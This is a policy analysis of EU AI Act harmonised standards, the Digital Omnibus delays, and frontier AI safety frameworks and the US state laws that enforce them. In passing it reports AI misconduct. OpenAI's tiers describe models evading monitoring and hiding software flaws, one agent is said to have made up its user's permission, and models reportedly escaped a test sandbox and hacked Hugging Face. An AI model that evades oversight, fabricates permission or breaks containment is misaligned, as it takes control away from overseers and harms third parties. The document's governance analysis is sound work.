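How much the provider loses depends on the product. The hiring agent's provider loses only the presumption, because the Act lets it assess its own system with or without a standard. Makers of some regulated products lose more, because EU product law sometimes lets a manufacturer avoid an outside assessment if it has applied harmonised standards. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, a manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI can use this option only if it has also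 applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all of the Act's requirements for the system. These manufacturers therefore cannot use the option until the Commission has provided a complete set. This helps explain Gornet's finding that European harmonised standards are often mandatory in practice.

A provider that follows the standard can still be found in breach, because an authority can rebut the presumption of conformity with evidence. A provider that has breached its high-risk duties faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Even if the system complies with the Act, the authority must order the provider to remove any danger it poses to people's health, safety or rights.

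A person who suffers harm can also sue, and *James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt* (2016) shows that the presumption may give the defendant little help. In that case, a builder sued the supplier of the crushed stone used as fill beneath a youth centre in Dublin. The stone contained pyrite, which can swell, and the building cracked. A harmonised standard covered this kind of stone, so Ireland's Supreme Court asked the EU's Court of Justice what the standard meant for the builder's claim.

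The Court of Justice held that a harmonised standard is part of EU law once the Commission has cited it, so the Court can interpret it. But it held that the standard did not bind the Irish courts when they decided whether the supplier had broken its contract. The presumption helped stone move freely between EU countries but did not settle whether this stone was good enough under the Irish law of sale.

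By the same reasoning, a customer could win a contract claim over a faulty AI system even if its provider had followed every standard. Injured people can claim separately under the EU's Product Liability Directive of 2024, which covers software and applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. Manufacturers must pay for injuries caused by a defective product even if they took care, and compliance with a voluntary standard is not a defence by itself.

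### What EN 18286 asks for

EN 18286:2026, on quality management, was the first of the new standards to complete all five steps. CEN opened the draft for comment on October 30, 2025, according to its catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence* (2025). On July 24, 2026, BSI, the British standards body, announced the standard's publication in *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026). The Commission cited the standard on October 14 through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, according to the tracking service Digital Policy Alert.

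A quality management system is a company's set of procedures for ensuring that its products meet requirements. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, had existed since 2023, but the Commission decided that its goals did not match those of the Act. EN 18286 defines quality more narrowly than businesses usually do. The October 2025 draft, which CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reproduces in part, defines it as fulfilling regulatory requirements and excludes customers' expectations.

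A representative clause of that draft begins, "The provider shall determine a strategy for compliance with regulatory requirements". The strategy must be in writing and cover at least five subjects: the quality management system itself, the Act's requirements for the AI system, monitoring after sale, serious incidents, and data.

An auditor could check this fairly easily by seeing whether the company has a written strategy that covers the five subjects and comparing that document with what the staff do.

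But neither this clause nor the standard as a whole limits how often an AI system may be wrong. The draft gives the example of a company that makes AI fall detectors and uses its own technical method, based on an in-depth risk assessment. Suppose two such companies each supply care homes in which residents fall 2,000 times a year. One designs its detector to catch 99% of falls and the other 95%, so the first misses 20 falls a year and the second misses 100. Both companies could satisfy EN 18286 if each wrote down its strategy, tested the detector against its own target, kept records and investigated failures.

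The Act requires providers to define measures and thresholds in advance, test a high-risk system against them, and state its accuracy in the instructions. A care home could therefore compare the two detectors before buying one. But the manufacturer still chooses the target, as it did under the engineering standards for driverless cars.

There is also some doubt about whether the presumption covers the duty in Article 17 to have a quality management system. The Act attaches the presumption to the requirements for AI systems, which the Commission's request to the standards bodies lists as Articles 9 to 15. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* nevertheless promotes the standard as a clearer route to showing conformity with Article 17, and an authority would probably find it hard to fault a company for using a standard that the Commission had cited for this purpose. Either way, a provider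 that follows only EN 18286 gains no presumption that its system is accurate or that people can oversee it properly.

### How late standards delayed the law

The original plan left companies more than a year to prepare. The Commission wanted the standards by April 2025, and the duties for listed uses such as hiring were to begin on August 2, 2026.

By October 2025 the drafts were so late that the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC agreed to shorten their procedure. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* explains that a small group of experts already working on the drafts would finish six of the most delayed ones. The wider working groups would then receive them for information and final comments. If the public consultation (the enquiry) on a draft went well, the national bodies would skip their usual formal vote.

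Under this shortcut, comments from the enquiry go into the next version of the standard, so CEN could publish a mistake that a reviewer had already spotted. If the Commission then cited the standard, companies could rely on the faulty text until somebody corrected it. CEN-CENELEC calls the measures exceptional and temporary, and stresses that the enquiry remains open to all national members and stakeholders. But a comment is less useful if the drafters can postpone dealing with it. The remaining safeguard is the Commission's review before it cites the standard.

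Even under this faster plan, the target was the last quarter of 2026, after the first duties were due to begin, so the EU changed the law. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the deadline.

| High-risk AI system | Example | Original start of duties | New start |
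|---|---|---|---|
| Listed uses | An agent that screens job applicants | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| Safety components of regulated products | AI that stops a lift door closing on someone | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

The regulation cites the late standards as a reason, because they made compliance more expensive than legislators had expected. It also cites member states' delays in setting up the authorities and assessment arrangements that the Act needs, a problem that finished standards alone would not have solved.

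The law may not have had to wait for the standards. According to the draft of EN 18286, the requirements in EU product laws are written so that assessors can apply them "even in the absence of harmonized standards". California took this approach with its safety cases for driverless cars. The AI Act also allows the Commission to write common specifications when a standards body misses its deadline. The Commission could have used that power, although its officials would have needed much of the same expertise and might also have been late. Postponing the rules was easier, but it delayed the new protections for people affected by high-risk systems, by 16 months for listed uses.

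The delay will last longer for some systems. A provider that lawfully sells even one unit of a high-risk system before the new date can keep selling that model without meeting the requirements until it significantly changes the design. A company that launched its hiring agent in November 2027 could therefore keep it exempt for years. Providers update AI agents so often that few designs will stay the same for long, but the exemption gives companies a reason to delay major improvements, including ones that would make an agent safer. Systems intended for public authorities lose this exemption in August 2030.

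### The remaining standards

EN 18286 covers only one of the ten areas in the Commission's request. In May 2026, CEN and CENELEC sent out a draft of their risk management standard, *AI Risk Management* (2026), for comment. Their logging standard, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), and cybersecurity standard, *prEN 18282* (2026), were also still drafts in July.

EN 18286 took just under a year from the start of its enquiry to citation. At that pace, the Commission would cite the risk management standard in spring 2027, leaving companies about seven months before the first duties begin. Skipping the formal vote could save some time, but the standard covers risks to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety, and objections to such a text could easily delay it.

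The Digital Omnibus requires the Commission to request further standards that help companies comply with both the AI Act and the law for their particular product. These should spare a manufacturer of medical devices, for example, from testing and documenting the same thing twice. But they are supposed to build on the standards that CEN and CENELEC have not yet finished.

### Robots and other machinery

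The Digital Omnibus also changed which law governs AI in machinery, including robots. For example, a warehouse robot arm might use AI and a camera to stop when a worker comes near. Under the original AI Act, the manufacturer of a high-risk system like this would have had to comply with both the Act and the EU's Machinery Regulation. Now nearly all of the manufacturer's duties will come from the Machinery Regulation.

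The Commission must add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to that regulation, and they must apply by August 2, 2028. These requirements must reflect the AI Act's requirements for systems and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. The robot's manufacturer should therefore have much the same duties as before, but in one law.

Until the Commission cites standards for AI in machinery, a manufacturer can rely on those cited under the AI Act. If its AI meets them, the authorities will presume that the AI also meets the machinery requirements for high-risk AI.

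The change is sensible for manufacturers, who already know the machinery rules and the assessors who apply them. But the AI Act's requirements no longer apply directly to robots, so if the Commission is late with the new machinery requirements, the robot arm will have to meet only the Machinery Regulation's existing general rules. The EU has just missed one set of deadlines for AI, so another delay is possible.

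The amended Act excludes from its high-risk rules AI that serves only purposes such as convenience, efficiency or quality control unrelated to safety. Software that decides which parcel a robot arm picks up first would normally be excluded. But the exclusion does not apply if a failure of the software would endanger someone. A failure in the software that plans the arm's path could endanger someone, because a bad path might swing the arm into a worker.

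Cars and aircraft were already treated the way machinery is now. A driverless taxi in Europe has to satisfy vehicle law, which uses type approval. For vehicles, the AI Act mainly requires the Commission to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes future rules. EN 18286 therefore matters more to a company selling an AI hiring agent than to one selling a driverless car.

### Who writes the standards

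Engineers have good reasons to want experts to write technical rules, since a legislator is unlikely to know how a logging system should record an agent's actions or how attackers corrupt training data. CEN-CENELEC reports that JTC 21 has the widest participation in the history of European AI standardisation, with members from small firms, universities and campaign groups as well as large companies. ANEC, which represents consumers in standard-setting, worked on EN 18286 from the beginning. It says in CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) that it expects the standard to give consumers stronger safeguards against unsafe, unfair or misleading AI.

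Some of the choices are not technical, however. Suppose the hiring agent wrongly rejects 5% of qualified applicants overall, but 8% of those over 50. An engineer can measure the difference, but whether employers may use the agent anyway depends on how much weight society gives to equal treatment. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* notes that CEN and CENELEC will have to make "broader discretionary choices" about the design and use of high-risk systems to protect fundamental rights.

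The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, opened that inquiry in September 2025. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI standards process faces probe* (2025) identifies the complainant as Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in EU politics. According to CADE's *EU Ombudswoman investigates transparency in AI standards process*, the group objected that CEN and CENELEC do not have to publish the names of the people who draft the standards or the minutes of their meetings, and argued that the Commission had failed to ensure a balance of interests among the drafters.

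On November 25, 2026, the European Ombudsman (2026) found no maladministration by the Commission. Two days later, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026) announced that she had asked the Commission for more openness in the standards bodies' work. These positions are compatible, because the Commission can follow its own procedures correctly while the bodies it relies on remain hard for outsiders to scrutinize. The Ombudsman has no authority over CEN and CENELEC, since they are private, and she cannot force the Commission to act.

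Publishing names and minutes would let outsiders see whether the companies that will have to follow a standard dominated its drafting, but it would not give the drafters the authority to decide how many older applicants an agent may wrongly reject. EN 18286 sets no limits, so each provider decides. If the coming accuracy standard did set a limit, a private committee would decide instead, subject to the Commission's review. Elected legislators would not choose the figure in either case, though they could still do so by writing the most contested limits into the Act and leaving the methods of measurement to the standards bodies.

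Common specifications would be a partial remedy. The Act allows the Commission to write them if a harmonised standard is late or does not adequately address fundamental rights. The European Parliament can dismiss the Commission, so the Commission has a better claim than JTC 21 to make such choices.

### Who can read the standards

If a standard is part of EU law, people have a strong case for free access to it. Public.Resource.Org, an American non-profit that publishes legal texts, and the Irish group Right to Know asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, three on toys and one on nickel released from coated objects. The Commission refused to provide them, to protect the commercial interests of the standards bodies, which earn money by selling standards.

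In March 2024, the Court of Justice ruled for the two groups in *Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know v Commission*, finding an overriding public interest in disclosing the four standards. Building on *James Elliott*, it reasoned that people may need to read a harmonised standard to find out whether a product complies with the law.

The judgment concerned documents that the Commission held and that somebody had asked to see, so it did not order CEN to put its whole catalogue online for free. In 2026, a standards shop was still selling EN 18286 as a PDF. A rejected applicant could rely on the judgment to ask the Commission for a copy and find out what the standard required of the hiring agent's provider, but would have to know that the standard existed and be willing to wait.

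The standards bodies' objection has some merit, because sales fund part of their work, and without that income somebody else would have to cover the cost. For AI this cost seems modest, given that the Commission already gives CEN and CENELEC grants to develop the standards for the Act.

The EU may change the system soon. The Commission has proposed replacing the EU's 2012 regulation on standardisation, but the European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on the proposal. Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, lists uncertainty about the legal status of harmonised standards and problems with access to them among the reasons for the change. The proposal includes new rules on transparency and inclusion. Adach works for OpenForum Europe, which promotes open-source software and welcomes the proposal.

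### How far the standards cover AI agents

The AI Act classifies a system as high-risk mainly by what it is used for, not by how independently it acts. A hiring agent counts as high-risk, but a coding agent that deletes a customer's files normally does not, however little supervision it has. The high-risk requirements would not apply to an agent used as an ordinary programming tool even if it made up its user's permission, as Claude Fable 5.1 did.

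Much of EN 18286 is useful for high-risk agents. The draft has sections on changes to a system, monitoring after sale and serious incidents, which all matter for software that behaves differently after an update. Its definition of foreseeable misuse includes interaction with other AI systems, so a provider that followed it would have to consider, for example, how an applicant's agent might try to manipulate a hiring agent.

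However, none of the draft's headings deals specifically with agents. An agent raises questions that a fall detector does not, such as which actions need a person's approval and how to stop it from using access that nobody meant to give it. A quality management system can require the provider to consider these questions, but it can't determine the answers. The standards on human oversight and cybersecurity are better places to set out those answers.

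The Digital Omnibus mentions agents once, in a list of codes for outside assessors, which EU law calls notified bodies. A notified body must use these codes to specify which kinds of AI it is competent to assess. "Agentic AI" appears under the last code, for emerging technologies that no other code covers. An authority can therefore ask whether an assessor understands agents, but the code creates no requirements for the agents themselves. The hiring agent's provider also doesn't need an outside assessor.

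Officials may be able to examine more than the standards cover. The Commission's AI Office supervises many of the systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, which would include a hiring agent that OpenAI built on GPT-6. Providers of general-purpose models have separate duties and a voluntary code of practice, which gives no presumption of conformity. Under the Digital Omnibus, the office can inspect a provider's premises, demand access to the system and require an explanation of how it works. If the provider refuses an inspection, the office can impose a penalty of up to 5% of the provider's average daily turnover for each day of delay. An inspector with those powers could test how the hiring agent treats older applicants, even if no standard sets a limit.

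## Company safety frameworks for advanced AI and the laws that enforce them

The EU's AI Act regulates a hiring agent because it is used for hiring. But one general-purpose model can run hiring agents, coding agents and thousands of other products, and some dangers come from the model's capabilities, whichever product it runs. For the most capable models, the most detailed rules about those dangers are usually in a safety framework, an AI developer's published policy for testing for and limiting severe risks from its models.

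Companies began writing these frameworks as voluntary promises. California now penalises a large developer that breaks its own framework, and New York will do the same from January 2027.

### What a framework contains

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. It focuses on severe harm, such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

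Loss of control matters most for AI agents that act on their own. It means that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. A model that can hide its actions from its supervisors belongs in this category whatever product it runs. OpenAI sorts models into three tiers:

| Tier | What the model can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finishes complex tasks but falls short of experts, and deceives people only in narrow, heavily prompted tests | Does slightly worse on a test when told to |
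| 2 | Matches an expert on long tasks and can reliably evade several kinds of monitoring | Hides flaws in software that expert reviewers miss |
| 3 | Beats the best experts at most complex projects, and monitoring can't rule out that it is evading control | Gains resources while people actively try to stop it |

Before releasing a model, OpenAI runs quick tests that stand in for the real danger, and it decides in advance what score would suggest a higher tier. A low score can rule that tier out. If the score is high, OpenAI runs slower checks, such as having experts try to make the model misbehave, and then makes a "holistic judgment". The company will not deploy the model until the risk that remains after safeguards is at an acceptable level.

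An outsider would struggle to apply this rule. Suppose OpenAI tells a model to hide a security flaw in each of 100 software updates, and expert reviewers miss 40 of them. The framework doesn't specify whether 40 is enough for Tier 2. It assigns no particular safeguard to any tier and does not quantify acceptable risk. OpenAI calls most of its loss-of-control tiers "exploratory" and has not defined any for manipulation.

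Some of this vagueness is unavoidable because researchers still lack good tests for several of the problems in the 2016 paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". But vague wording leaves the company to decide what its promise means and whether it has kept that promise.

Frameworks also differ between companies. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and for AI that automates research. The company removed its references to cyber operations in February 2026, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund), an analysis from the research organisation GovAI. Yet OpenAI, in another of its frameworks, gave its GPT-6 Astra model the highest rating for cyberattack risk. A customer can't tell which model is safer by comparing the two companies' policies.

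### Promises at the White House and in Seoul

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Among other things, they promised to test their models' security before release, report publicly what the models could and couldn't do, and protect unreleased model weights (the numbers produced by training, which a thief would need to run a copy). Nine more companies joined later. The commitments did not specify when a model would be too dangerous to release.

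At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to define the point at which a severe risk would become intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that point. But each company chose its own thresholds, and nobody had the power to punish a company that ignored them.

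*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the 16 companies that had signed the first set of commitments. It used a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments and gave credit only for behaviour that a company had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only a little over 50%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, with 11 companies scoring zero.

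A company that scored zero may still have guarded its model weights well, since it has good reason not to publish security details that could help thieves. But the public couldn't tell which companies had kept this promise, so companies gained little credit for keeping it and lost little by breaking it.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks that twelve companies published after the Seoul summit. It used 65 criteria based on risk management in safety-critical industries, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%. The criteria are stricter than anything the companies promised in Seoul, so a low score doesn't mean that a company broke its promises. Still, the companies generally failed to state in numbers how much risk they would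 tolerate, and the engineering standards for driverless cars have the same gap.

### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023. As late as May 2025, its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the framework as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. This implied that the company would pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities.

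Version 3.0, in February 2026, removed that language. It divides safety measures into those Anthropic will take whatever its competitors do and more ambitious ones it recommends for the whole industry. Strong protection against governments stealing model weights moved from the first group to the second.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. Its thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous" than it expected. In biology, for instance, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low. But those tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high, and laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available before the trials ended. Governments had also been slower to act than Anthropic hoped, and some safeguards it had planned might be impossible for one company to achieve alone.

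The main argument was that if one developer pauses and its competitors don't, the least careful companies set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. This argument depends on comparing a model with what rivals have already released. In an invented example, a poorly protected model would create a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe if it were the only one in the world, but it adds only 0.1 percentage points because four rivals have already released similar models. A company with an absolute limit of 0.5% would have to hold the model back, but a company that counts only the added risk could release it.

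The reasoning may be right for each company, but if all five follow it, none of them ever has to stop. Anthropic accepts this, and concludes in its current policy that the best way to carry out its industry-wide recommendations is probably for third parties to oversee all the leading developers and decide whose safety arguments are adequate. With this conclusion, the company that pioneered voluntary frameworks comes close to admitting that they are not enough on their own.

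Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the new version, mainly because it dropped the pause commitment. They became more positive because the old policy already had an escape clause, in a footnote, for cases where a competitor lacked similar safeguards, and because they thought it better to be honest about constraints than to keep a promise the company would not follow in practice. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and added a roadmap of public safety goals, which are not hard commitments, and a risk report every three to six months. These reports cover some models that the company uses only internally. But Anthropic still sets the goals, and it mostly judges its own progress because outside review of the reports is required only in narrow circumstances.

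Others thought Anthropic had broken a promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi wrote that the company had abandoned many previous commitments, including one not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. Williams and Freund agree that Anthropic let people believe the pause commitment was firmer than it was.

Anthropic has also raised a threshold that matters for agents. The old policy required a written case explaining how the company had reduced the risks once a model could do the work of one of its entry-level researchers. Version 3.4 applies when models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or when AI plausibly doubles the pace of progress. If models normally become nine times more powerful in a year, by a measure that combines computing power and efficiency, doubling the pace would make them 81 times (9 × 9) more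 powerful in a year. An agent could do a great deal of unsupervised research before reaching either threshold.

OpenAI had made a related change in April 2025, when it revised its Preparedness Framework so that it could relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to check first that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to announce any change it made.

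### The laws in California, New York and the EU

Three sets of rules now back these frameworks: California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and the EU's AI Act together with its code of practice for general-purpose models.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | Since January 1, 2026 | From January 1, 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
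| Companies with the fullest duties | Over $500 million in yearly revenue, with a model trained on more than 10²⁶ operations | Over $500 million in yearly revenue, with a frontier model | Providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
| Main documents | Public framework, public report on each new model, regular summaries of internal risks to the state | Public framework and other disclosures | Framework and report on each model, both for the EU's AI Office |
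| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Required level of safety | None beyond the company's own framework | None in the Act itself | A general duty to assess and reduce systemic risks |

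California's *SB 53* (2025) lists ten subjects that a company's framework must address, including risk thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, and the risk that a model used inside the company will evade oversight. The company must "write, implement, comply with" and publish the framework. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results before or when it releases a new model. But a framework can address all ten subjects and still set thresholds so high that no model will ever reach them.

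*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by experts for the governor, recommended an approach it called "trust but verify". Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, explains that SB 53 deliberately lets companies design their own practices, because they have most of the expertise, while the state checks their claims. The evidence this produces should help legislators write better rules later, which is a good reason not to fix detailed thresholds in a statute while the tests are still poor.

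Verification is the weaker part of the law. An earlier version of the bill required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed this requirement in response to opposition, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. They also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million. The law now relies on reports from the companies themselves and protection for whistleblowers. Employees who work on these risks can report a violation to the state's Attorney General, and the company may not retaliate. This protection could be the law's most useful check, since staff are often the only people who know whether the company ran a test properly.

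New York's RAISE Act was originally tougher. Amendments in March 2026 cut its maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Davis Polk describes the Act's central duty, to implement, publish and adhere to a framework, as much the same as California's. But Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the Act also gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules. The department could use this power to demand much more detail than California does, though it is less clear that it could set a safety threshold. Illinois has passed a similar law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

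Of the three, only the European rules set a safety duty that doesn't depend on the company's own framework, so a company can follow its framework and still break the rules by leaving too much risk. The duty to reduce systemic risk comes from the AI Act. The code of practice is a voluntary way of meeting it, and companies that sign promise not to go ahead with a model unless its risks are acceptable. Each company proposes its own definition of "acceptable", but the AI Office can disagree, and the European Commission can ultimately restrict a model or order the company to withdraw it from the market. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025, so it doesn't have to follow the code's detailed procedures, but the Act still applies to it.

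Companies can write a framework for these laws quickly. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, offers a free template based mainly on the European code, with example wording and placeholders. A template makes frameworks easier to compare, but it also means a polished document is weak evidence of careful work.

### Alleged breaches by OpenAI

A watchdog group, the Midas Project, has accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 over several model releases in 2026. The first allegation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February. OpenAI rated the model's cyber risk as "high", and the Midas Project argued that the company's framework then required safeguards against a model acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI replied that the framework required these safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods, but Fortune (2026) reported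 that the company called the framework's wording "ambiguous".

That reply shows why it is hard to enforce a text that the defendant wrote. A court normally interprets an unclear statute by looking at what the legislature intended, but a company writes its own framework and can explain what it meant after someone accuses it of a breach.

The second set of allegations is stronger. According to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI published no risk tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra, all released after it adopted the Frontier Governance Framework in May. It instead assessed these models under its Preparedness Framework, which the Midas Project says has no assessment for loss of control. OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" in its compliance.

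OpenAI can point out that its framework commits it to estimating risks with tiers only "where appropriate and practicable", and does not plainly promise to publish each model's tier. But SB 53 separately requires a summary of every catastrophic risk assessment that a company carries out under its framework. If OpenAI assessed Astra for loss of control, it should have published a summary of the result. If it did not, it would have to explain why it skipped a category it had chosen to include.

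Only the Attorney General can sue a company for these penalties, so the Midas Project's allegations have no legal effect by themselves. As of early December 2026, no company appears to have been penalized under SB 53.

A more serious event in July fell outside the law's reporting rules. OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a contained testing environment, exploited security weaknesses to reach the internet, and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that some experts doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented its own safeguards against misaligned models inside the company.

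In this hack, an autonomous system caused harm that its designers had not intended, but it did not qualify as a "critical safety incident" under SB 53. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts only if it results from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer can count without hurting anyone, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called its failure to cover the hack a mistake.

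Driverless cars are subject to much stricter reporting rules than advanced AI. California requires reports of hard braking and immobilised taxis, while an AI developer does not have to report a break-in at another company. Near misses are especially valuable in this field because they can show which safeguards failed before a catastrophe happens.

In August, OpenAI asked that California's SB 53 "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The company had lobbied against the bill a year earlier, and one expert told Fortune (2026) that tougher rules might also protect its lead by hindering competitors. That motive would not make the proposal wrong, but it is a reason to examine which safeguards OpenAI wants.

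### Can a company rewrite its way out?

If the law only holds a company to its own framework, the company can reduce its legal duty by editing the framework. SB 53 allows this without permission. The company must publish a material change within 30 days, with a justification, but no official decides whether the justification is adequate. OpenAI could amend its framework to make clear that its risk tiers are for internal use, which would make future releases without tiers much harder to challenge.

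Defenders of the law can reply that publication and the ban on false statements discourage companies from weakening their safeguards. A company that does so has to do it in public, where customers, journalists and its own staff will notice. It can't legally keep an impressive framework and quietly ignore it, because the law prohibits both breaking the framework and making misleading claims about compliance.

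The second half of this reply is convincing, because a company that broke a safety promise before 2026 faced mostly embarrassment, and now it can face a lawsuit. The ban also covers false statements about a company's "management of catastrophic risk" in general, not just those about its official framework. Anthropic keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy separate from the document it uses to comply with SB 53, but a materially false claim about how it manages such risks under that policy could still break the law. The law exempts statements that the company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. This exception protects honest mistakes, but it could also protect a company that interprets its own vague wording generously.

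The deterrent against openly lowering a standard is much weaker. Anthropic published its February changes with a long explanation, and critics noticed at once, but the company has not restored its promise to pause. Concern for reputation may discourage careless or embarrassing changes, but it is less likely to stop a company that believes it needs the change to survive in the market, which is when the promise matters most.

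The fines add little pressure to comply. The maximum is $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue, or about 18 hours of sales, for a company just over the $500 million revenue threshold for the full duties. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, it is less than an hour of sales. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of revenue would cost the larger company $300 million.

Penalising broken promises can lead companies to make weaker ones. The Attorney General could more easily prove a violation by a company that commits to stopping deployment if reviewers miss 10 of 100 hidden flaws than by one that commits to a "holistic judgment". Anthropic and OpenAI now each have a legal document and a separate voluntary policy. OpenAI describes its legal document as meeting "baseline legal requirements" and its voluntary policy as covering practices that go further. This separation is understandable, since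 Anthropic's voluntary policy deals with some dangers that the statute doesn't mention, but the state can most easily enforce the less ambitious document.

A legal minimum would solve much of this problem, and legislators could create one without setting every threshold. They could require an independent assessor to approve any change that weakens a safeguard, or forbid companies from relaxing a threshold after a model has crossed it. The second rule would be especially easy to check, because both versions of the framework and their dates are public.

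### Federal pressure on the states, and voluntary review

The federal government has so far tried to limit state AI laws without replacing them with a binding safety law. In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order can't repeal a state law; that would take an act of Congress or a court ruling. In March 2026 the administration sent Congress a framework that called for overriding burdensome state laws, but it had not become binding law when CPO Magazine reported on it in June. SB 53 remained in effect in November, when Ziosi described how California should implement it.

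On June 2, 2026, the president signed another order, which creates a voluntary review of new models. A developer can give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before release so that agencies can check for national security risks, particularly from cyberattacks. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* explains that a classified benchmarking process will determine which models are covered. The president had planned to sign a similar draft in May but held off because of concerns about American competitiveness, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

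Unlike SB 53, the review gives outsiders access to the model before its public release. But a company can decline to take part, and the order doesn't require it to delay release if the agencies find a problem. The Decoder reported that Anthropic welcomed the order, while OpenAI called for compulsory testing of the most powerful models before release and for independent audits.

The government does have other powers, and it used one within days. On June 12, it took action under export controls because of concerns about the cybersecurity implications of Anthropic's latest models, according to BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026). Developers will remember that when they decide whether to cooperate with a voluntary review. As with NHTSA's guidance on driverless cars, it will be hard to tell how much they cooperate because of the voluntary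 text and how much because of the powers behind it. Export controls are also a crude substitute for a safety rule, because they are meant to control who gets a technology, and a developer can't learn from them in advance which tests its model has to pass.

### A shared limit, measured by perplexity

If companies weaken their frameworks because of competition, a limit they all accept might prevent this. On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The Next Web reported the proposal in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

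The suggested yardstick, from OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, at each step, assigns a probability to the word that actually comes next. Over *N* words with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ:

perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ) ÷ *N*)

A model that gives every correct word a probability of 0.2 has a perplexity of 5, as if it were choosing among five equally likely words each time. A lower perplexity is better. Anyone with the model and an agreed set of texts can calculate this single number, which makes it a far more exact standard than "superior to the most expert humans".

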